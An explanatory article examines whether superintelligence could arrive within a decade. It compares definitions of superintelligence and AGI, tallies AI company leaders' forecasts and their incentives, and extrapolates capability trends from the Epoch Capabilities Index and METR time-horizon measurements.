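# Whether superintelligence could arrive within a decade, and the technical obstacles in the way

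## What a forecast of superintelligence claims

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists as of December 2026, but leaders of the main AI companies have forecast one within about ten years, and some expect it much sooner. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. A system that could do any desk job about as well as an ordinary person would count as AGI. To count as superintelligence, it would also have to beat the best chemists at chemistry, the best lawyers at law, and the best experts in nearly every other field.

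The wording of the milestone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey cited in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task without help, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that met the first description should also meet the second, yet the dates are 69 years apart. The blog Planned Obsolescence estimates that even for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

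### Definitions in use

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote the classic definition of superintelligence, describing an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design still better ones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence more loosely as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Neither specified how large the margin must be or how to measure it.

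Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a five-level scale that rates how well a system performs separately from how broad it is. Their "Competent AGI" performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while no human can match a system at the top level. A system can therefore be both superhuman and narrow. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) classifies AlphaGo this way, since it beats the best humans at the board game Go and does nothing else. The paper's definition of superintelligence, taken from Morris, requires unmatched performance on "a wide range of tasks", which is looser than Bostrom's "virtually all".

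*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar by comparing artificial superintelligence (ASI) with large groups of experts instead of single people. As a rough guide, ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The comparison is limited to 2010 technology because a group with unlimited technology could first build a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

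Economists use the word "superintelligence" differently. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that employ both people and machines. It starts with the set of all average skill profiles that a firm could reach by mixing human workers. An AI inside that set is "minimal AGI". An AI more competent than every human in every productive domain is "supercompetent", even if it coordinates badly with others. An AI is "superintelligent" only if it dominates the whole human set, coordination included.

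Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has offered a definition of superintelligence that depends on a single kind of achievement and doesn't require broad ability. According to Fortune, he told the newspaper *Die Welt* in September 2025 that AI might within a couple of years make "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own", and that this would start to feel like superintelligence to him.

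The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly avoids the term AGI and works with narrower milestones. Two of them recur in the forecasts of late 2026:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's model makes it more exact. The AI must show "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments, equal to a staff in which every researcher is as good as the best one. It may use 1% of the company's computing power for this. It must also be able to do all the company's coding with 5%.
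- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** This is AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In the model's test, the system gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and must then be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

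TED-AI is close to superintelligence as defined at the start of this section. The AI Futures Project reserves the term "ASI" for a system that is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. If the best human were four standard deviations above the median, an ASI would be twelve above the median.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to call AI in general "Super Intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), so the word alone no longer identifies the milestone being forecast.

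### One system under each definition

An AI system could plausibly prove theorems no mathematician has managed to prove, do most other desk work about as well as an ordinary person, and lose money whenever it runs a business. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. The 2026 results they list include an AI-built proof about the equations of fluid flow and a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts.

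| Definition | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|
| Good | No. Running a business is an intellectual activity, and many people do it better. |
| Bostrom | No. It exceeds humans in one domain, not in virtually all. |
| Morris and colleagues | Superhuman in the narrow sense, and Competent AGI overall. |
| Genewein and colleagues | AGI, but not ASI. |
| *Organizing Intelligence* | It fits none of the three categories: too good at mathematics to lie within the human range, too weak elsewhere to dominate it. |
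| Altman | Yes, if its theorems were beyond unaided humans. |
| SAR | Undecided. This depends on coding and research taste; business sense is irrelevant. |
| TED-AI | No. It is merely average at most remote work. |

If a system surpassed the best human in every ability except business, Good's definition would still exclude it. Bostrom's would probably include it, since "virtually all" allows for one weak domain. The TED-AI test allows a system to fall short in 5% of remote jobs, so the result would depend on how many remote jobs need the business judgment it lacks.

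Altman's criterion is the easiest to meet but also the hardest to check. Mathematicians can confirm that a proof is correct and new, but not that people would never have found it. On a lenient reading, the mathematics of 2026 already meets the criterion, so a forecast in Altman's sense can come true while one in Bostrom's sense is still unresolved.

### What a testable forecast states

To be checkable later, a forecast must state a milestone, a date, a probability, and the conditions under which it applies. Lifland and colleagues came close to this in November 2026, when they gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 and forecast that SAR would likely arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

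A forecast's date has to refer to a specific event. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that people who discuss "timelines" may mean the time until a system with certain abilities exists, until it has some effect in the physical world, or until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart. For example, a laboratory could have a system that passes the TED-AI test while most offices still work as before.

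A forecast that gives a single year without a probability is easy to misread. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which the decisive events fall in 2027, and many readers took that year for a firm prediction. A note added in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been the most likely single year at the time of publication, while the medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because the distribution has a long tail. AI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive many decades from now, and these late possibilities make the median later without changing the most likely year. Even a forecast with a probability is difficult to score on its own. A 50% forecast is consistent with either outcome, so a forecaster's record only becomes informative over many questions.

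The condition about slowdowns matters more in 2026 than it used to because a pause is now a serious proposal. If governments halted frontier development in 2027 and no TED-AI appeared, the forecast wouldn't be wrong, because its condition would not have been met. To estimate what will happen, a reader also has to factor in the chance of a halt, which is a political judgment.

The milestone would also be hard to observe. The SAR definition depends on a choice between a company's people and its AI, which companies are unlikely to face in that form because they can keep both. Planned Obsolescence proposes a numerical version, in which AI research is fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. This is more exact, but nobody will fire the staff to test it.

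The same post separates three stages in any sector. At "adequacy", machines left alone can make some progress, however slow. At "parity", removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner only slows the machine down. The author thought that AI research might already be near adequacy, but expected no clear sign when it reached that stage, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. Evaluators will therefore have to infer such milestones from indirect measurements.

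### How developers make the models

Most current forecasts concern systems built around large language models. Such a model processes text as tokens, which are on average slightly shorter than a word, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The calculation depends on the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, so the model's first predictions are random too.

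In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because these help it predict text.

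Pretraining loss measures how badly the finished model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens in that text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Its perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, would be 8, the same uncertainty as in a choice among eight equally likely options. No model can reach a loss of zero, because human writing is not fully predictable.

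Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a model that applies all its parameters to every token, a common approximation for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Compute grows with both parameters and tokens, so developers who want to scale up usually need more text as well as more chips.

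Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job, and receives a reward that depends on the result. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write an example solution, so the method can in principle make a system better than the human examples it learned from. But it needs some way to grade the result, and when the task is running a business, the result may not be clear for years.

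Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools and letting it work in a loop. The model issues a command, such as running a program or searching the web, and uses the result to choose the next step. It can keep notes, but its parameters normally stay fixed during this work, so it does not lastingly improve at the job by doing it, as a new employee would.

### A trend, obstacles and a feedback loop

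Most forecasts of superintelligence begin with a trend. Genewein and colleagues multiply three approximate yearly growth rates: 1.5-fold for computing power per dollar, 2.5-fold for investment in computing hardware, and 3-fold for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would increase effective compute by a factor of ten billion.

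If effective compute grew tenfold every year for a decade, it would increase ten billion times, but AI would not necessarily become ten billion times more capable. If each further step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, ability would rise steadily, by one step a year. If ability instead grows in proportion to compute, it would rise exponentially. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, along with anything in between. A forecaster therefore has to extrapolate measured abilities as well as inputs, and estimate how many steps remain before superintelligence.

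Several obstacles could slow the trend. The AI Futures Project expects that limits on chip production, investment or energy may slow the growth of inputs. Text is another input, and Hughes and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers might soon run out of high-quality data. More of the same training might also fail to teach systems to learn on the job, learn from few examples, judge work that has no checkable answer, or keep making discoveries indefinitely. Unlike a shortage of chips, these obstacles may not be removable with money alone.

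A feedback loop could make AI progress faster than the current trend. If AI speeds up AI research, better AI arrives sooner and speeds up research further. Suppose that research speed doubled whenever AI ability doubled, and that the first doubling took a year. The next would take six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. No real process does this, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to flatten the curve well before that point, though they consider it unknown at what level this would happen. One likely friction is limited computing power for experiments, since a company with a million automated researchers would still have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips.

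## What industry leaders have forecast

Leaders of AI companies have publicly forecast superintelligence since 2023. Most name a milestone and a rough date, but few give a probability. Several of the best-known forecasts are about AGI instead.

### OpenAI: "this decade" and "a few thousand days"

On May 22, 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short essay on controlling future systems. They called it "conceivable" that within ten years, or by May 2033, AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They described superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI", but the milestone they dated is more modest, since a system could beat experts in most domains and still trail them in many others. "Conceivable" is also a weak claim, because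 it could describe an event with a 5% chance.

Six weeks later OpenAI announced a research team for controlling superintelligent systems. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's heads, Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". That moved the date from 2033 to about 2030. In a footnote they acknowledged "a lot of uncertainty" about the speed of progress and said they had chosen to aim for the more difficult target. Their date is therefore closer to a planning assumption than to a prediction.

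The phrase that people quote most often came a year later. On September 23, 2024, Altman (2024), in *The Intelligence Age*, wrote that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days", adding that it might take longer. The dates work out as follows:

- **2,000 days.** Five years from the post is 1,826 days, including one leap day. The remaining 174 days end on March 16, 2030.
- **3,000 days.** Eight years is 2,922 days, including two leap days. The remaining 78 days end on December 10, 2032.

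Ten years is 3,652 days, so Altman's "a few thousand days" covers most of a decade. Even 2,000 days is about five and a half years, so on the natural reading he was no bolder than most experts, who gave five years according to the technology outlet VentureBeat. VentureBeat called his forecast much sooner than theirs, but it had converted only a single thousand days, which is 2.7 years.

Altman's later statements are bolder. Fortune reported that in September 2025 he told *Die Welt* he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models doing things that people cannot. In a speech in India on February 19, 2026, reproduced in full in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said OpenAI believed that, on the current trajectory, "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. Two years from that speech is February 2028, two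 years earlier than the 2,000-day reading of his 2024 post.

In the same speech, Altman said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them. This is a different milestone because it concerns the total amount of thinking, not its quality. A company could in principle reach it by running enough copies of a system no better than an ordinary office worker. Altman also said that superintelligence would, "at some point on its development curve", be able to run a major company better than any executive and do better research than the best scientists. An early version might not be able to do either. He added that OpenAI could be wrong.

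### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and forecasts "powerful AI" instead. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic's description of the milestone includes intellectual abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners and the ability to use any interface people use for digital work. Only AI that exceeds those intellectual abilities would count as superintelligence, so AI could reach the milestone without being superintelligent.

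In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he expected it in one year and not in ten (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Amodei gave a 90% chance that it would arrive within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three.

These two numbers are consistent if the chance of arrival is the same every year, given that the system has not arrived yet. A 50% chance over three years then implies about 21% a year, which gives 90% over ten years. "One to three years" therefore covers only half of the cases, and in the other half the wait is longer, sometimes by many years. The match may be a coincidence, however, since Amodei did not derive his 90% this way. He set aside about 5% for disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed chip factories, and another 5% for the possibility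 that AI would not master tasks whose results are hard to verify. At another point in the conversation, he put the ten-year figure at 95% or even 99%.

Amodei's forecasts about programming show how easily a prediction can change when people repeat it. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, according to *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026). A month later he told Patel that AI would handle programming from end to end in "one or two years", and complained that people had misunderstood his earlier predictions. When he forecast that AI would write 90% of lines of code, some took him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He described several stages between those two: AI writes all the code, then does 90% of the whole job, including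 setup, testing and memos, then does all of today's tasks. Even then, engineers could still find higher-level work.

### Hassabis, Legg and the date of AGI

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast the most. In January 2026 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving "within the decade", Kahn reported, and also put it five to ten years away. "The decade" could mean the years to 2030 or the next ten years. Hassabis thought that AGI might require one or two more breakthroughs, and that systems still had to learn continuously, learn from few examples, and improve their long-term memory, reasoning and planning.

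In April, Hassabis considered AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years. The latest date in his range moved from January 2036 to October 2029 in nine months.

Hassabis has kept a demanding definition of AGI. In January he defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including those of the greatest scientists and artists, and the October reports give much the same definition. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, also mentions his "Einstein Test". One version requires an AI that knows only the science from before 1901 to derive Einstein's 1905 results, including special relativity. A system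 that passed would be much better at physics than most people, so AGI in this sense is closer to superintelligence than AGI as usually defined.

Hassabis shortened his forecast three times within a year, which could reflect a run of surprisingly good results. But forecasters who make full use of the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so the three changes could also mean that he adjusted too little each time. In that case, two to three years may still be too long.

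Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, has barely changed his forecast. Frontier Voices' *Superintelligence*, a summary of public statements, reports that since 2009 he has forecast a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). That is a strong claim with only thirteen months left, but minimal AGI is a low bar. A system reaches it when it no longer fails in surprising ways, such as missing something that an ordinary person would find easy. Legg expected full AGI about a decade later, with superintelligence to follow, so his forecast is compatible with no superintelligence before the late 2030s.

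Others think that AGI has arrived. 程 (2026) reported in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a round-up for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that Brockman declared the start of the AGI era when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Three days later, a podcast host asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, how many years away AGI was. Huang answered that it was already here, but then put the chance of thousands of AI agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. By Hassabis's definition, this contradicts Huang's first answer, because people built Nvidia.

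### Musk and Son

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has given the earliest dates for a milestone above human level. Fortune reported in September 2025 that he believed AI would surpass the smartest human by 2026. By October 2026 he was predicting this for 2026 or 2027, according to 程. This milestone does not specify what the AI must be smarter at. He is forecasting superintelligence if it means nearly everything, but the mathematical results of 2026 may already qualify if a few subjects are enough.

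Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that AI 10,000 times smarter than humans would arrive within ten years. Any system that fit this description would be a superintelligence, but the figure of 10,000 has no clear meaning because no accepted scale measures intelligence in such multiples.

| Speaker and date | Milestone | Level | Forecast date | Stated probability |
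|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Beyond experts in most domains | Superintelligence, loosely defined | By May 2033 | None ("conceivable") |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | By about 2030 | None ("could") |
| Son, June 2024 | 10,000 times smarter than humans | Superintelligence | By 2034 | None |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | 2030 to 2032, for 2,000 to 3,000 days | None ("possible") |
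| Hassabis, January 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | AGI, strictly defined | "Within the decade" | 50% |
| Altman, February 2026 | Early superintelligence | Superintelligence | About 2028 | None ("may") |
| Amodei, February 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | On the line between the two | By 2029; by 2036 | About 50%; 90% |
| Brockman, September 2026 | "AGI era" | AGI | Already here | Not applicable |
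| Hassabis, October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | AGI, strictly defined | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None |
| Musk, October 2026 | Smarter than the smartest human | Unclear | 2026 or 2027 | None |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | AGI, loosely defined | Before 2028 | 65% |

Only Hassabis, Amodei and Legg gave probabilities, and none of those probabilities was for a milestone that is clearly superintelligence. Estimating the probability of superintelligence by 2036 from these statements requires an assumption about how long it would take to get there from AGI. If AGI arrived in 2029, the date Hassabis gave, superintelligence could follow in 2030 if AI researchers then improved the technology quickly, or in the 2040s if they ran into obstacles.

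### LeCun's dissent

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. He argued at Davos in January 2026, as Kahn reported, that language is easy compared with the physical world. AI can pass the bar exam and write code, but there are no domestic robots and no cars that drive themselves under all conditions. LeCun attributes this to the lack of a "world model", an internal model that predicts what will happen next and connects causes with effects. People plan by predicting the consequences of their actions, and he cannot imagine a reliable agent that does not do the same.

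LeCun objects to the method but not to the goal. He left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that aims to learn world models from video. Its models are meant to predict events at an abstract level rather than each pixel of the next frame. He is still much less hopeful about dates than the others. 程 reported that, at best, LeCun expects the next five years to show that this research is on the right path.

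LeCun and the other leaders disagree mainly about whether a model that learns from text, and then from trial and error on computer tasks, also learns to predict consequences. The lack of robots does not settle this, since some milestones, such as the AI Futures Project's TED-AI, cover only remote jobs. But if LeCun is right about planning, the problem should also appear in office work, because an agent that runs a project has to foresee the results of its decisions. Hassabis took a middle position in January, expecting AGI but not from models built exactly like those of the time.

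### Inside knowledge and incentives

Company leaders see models before the public does. According to Fortune, Altman has said that OpenAI built models more advanced than GPT-5 but lacked the infrastructure to release them. Amodei told Patel that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves. Such knowledge is most useful for forecasting the next several months, and is little help in predicting whether progress will stall in 2031.

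Leaders who can see their companies' unreleased work also disagree. When Hassabis and Amodei appeared together at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, while Amodei expected AI to do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. Some of this gap comes from their different definitions, since a system could do excellent research and still lack some human abilities. The rest must come from how they judged the same kind of evidence.

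The leaders also gain if investors believe them. The technology site TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion when Altman wrote of "a few thousand days". Huang sells the chips the models run on, and LeCun's AMI Labs is worth more if language models fail.

The need for money could help explain why Altman and Amodei, who depended more on investors, gave earlier dates in January 2026 than Hassabis, whose laboratory belongs to one of the world's most profitable companies. Hassabis's later decision to cut years from his forecast is harder to explain this way. He also runs a drug company, Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, and 澎湃新闻 counted its progress among the grounds for his new date. But he had already begun to shorten his forecast in April, and by the time of the October reports he had handed over the daily management of DeepMind.

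Some leaders held these beliefs before their companies existed. Legg made his forecast in 2009, a year before he helped found DeepMind. Amodei told Patel that in 2017, years before Anthropic existed, he wrote down his main hypothesis that progress depends on a few inputs such as computing power, data and training time, and hardly at all on clever new methods. By 2019 he thought there might be a 50% chance that it would work out. Investors cannot have caused these views. A more likely bias is that people who expect powerful AI soon are the ones who start companies to build it. Their sincerity then doesn't show that they are right, because those who expected slow progress went into other work and are not asked for forecasts.

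A leader who was certain of powerful AI by 2027 should buy as many chips as possible, so spending is another test of what leaders believe. Patel raised this with Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, was more cautious than its rivals. Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic would have to order the computing power a year or two ahead. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt, and with fivefold annual growth it would be just $250 billion. Amodei said he was unsure how fast customers would adopt the technology, not whether it would arrive. His answer is coherent, but it makes his caution consistent with almost any forecast, so one can infer little about his beliefs from Anthropic's spending.

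The same leaders have asked for a slower pace, which is the best evidence against a purely financial explanation for their forecasts. In May 2023, OpenAI suggested that companies might agree to limit how much the capability of the best models grows each year. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block risky training, and that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An executive who forecast superintelligence only to attract money would have little reason to propose letting governments block training.

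There are two objections to this. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Warnings about a product's power can also advertise the product. Both objections may be partly right, and a 90-day wait would do a leading company little harm if its rivals had to wait too. But a government veto could do it great harm, and investors who expect fast growth would not normally welcome one.

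Incentives probably affect which forecasts industry leaders publicize, and how vaguely they word them, more than what they believe. If incentives heavily biased their forecasts, the short-range ones should also have been far too optimistic, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. The leaders' forecasts for the 2030s have not been tested in this way.

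## How fast AI capabilities are rising

Forecasters mostly extrapolate two measures of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they would take a person. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before.

### Merging many tests into one index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it is useful for comparing models only for a while. Early on, nearly all models score close to zero, and a few years later nearly all score close to 100%, so no single benchmark can rank both the models of 2020 and those of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, solves this with a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams (Epoch AI, *Methodology*).

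The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. In its S-shaped form, the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Three equal increases in capability then raise the score to 73%, 88% and 95%, so steady progress seems to slow near the top. An algorithm searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce all the known scores.

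Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 88% on it. On a harder test, B scores 50% and model C scores 88%. If scores rise equally steeply with capability on both tests, C is as far above B as B is above A, even though A and C were never given the same test.

Epoch AI's capability scale has no maximum, and its unit is arbitrary, fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November, according to Epoch's November 11 newsletter, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. A five-point gain would take about four months at the estimated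 rate, but Claude Fable 5.2 came out only two months after GPT-6 Astra. This is weak evidence of a faster trend, because one model can beat a trend by luck or because its developer spent unusually heavily on it.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examined a similar jump in the spring of 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. But when outsiders converted its score to Epoch's scale, the model was on the industry-wide trend. Todd suggested that Anthropic had been behind and may have caught up. A company can improve faster than it did before by catching up with its rivals, without speeding up progress in the best AI overall.

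Ten more years of growth at 14 points a year would take the record ECI score from 174 to about 314, but nobody knows what a model with that score could do. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The statistical model used to build the scale determines the size of each step.

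Placing people on the scale would help, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to do this by adding several tiers of human ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each test one difficulty for everyone, but some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI, so the analysis splits ability into four separate skills. A forecaster can use the ECI to judge whether progress is speeding up, but not to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

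### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to understand, the time a task takes a human professional. It pays people in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can under generally the same conditions as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours would give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

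METR then runs the model six times on every task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task, the curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the probability is one half when *t* equals *h*. The exponent *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Todd gave a horizon of 14 hours at 50% reliability and one hour at 80%. These two numbers imply a *β* of about 0.53, which means that success falls very slowly as tasks get longer. The model would succeed on 41% of 28-hour tasks and fail about one ten-minute task in eleven.

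A 14-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 14 hours, which AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks rather than the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long task also has to be a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task.

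The measured growth rate depends on the period and the tasks used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time of models' time horizons at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, which METR rounds to seven months. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The three figures are equivalent to growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper.

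METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), crediting The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

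Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, returning to a doubling every seven months. The argument was that companies had gained a lot by rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, but could not keep multiplying it so quickly once it took up a sizable share of all training compute. The argument is reasonable, but the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

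Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made the opposite mistake. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week, or 40 hours, reached the top of her range four months before the end of the year, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

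Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked whether the trend is an artifact of the method and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as they get longer. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4, at under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour, so part of the fast growth in those years reflects the scale rather than the models. The scale can't explain the later rise from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, because that growth was entirely above the easier range.

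The times people took to complete the tasks are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

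### When the horizon would reach a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Reaching that from a horizon of 40 hours would take a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. The table also shows two earlier starting points, including 16 hours in March 2026, the longest horizon METR considered reliable with its old tasks.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
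|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 7.4 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 7.0 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | 5.6 | July 2028 | December 2029 |

If the horizon doubles every four months, all three starting points give the same date, July 2028, because the horizon grew at about that rate during 2026. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest update, the date would be May 2028.

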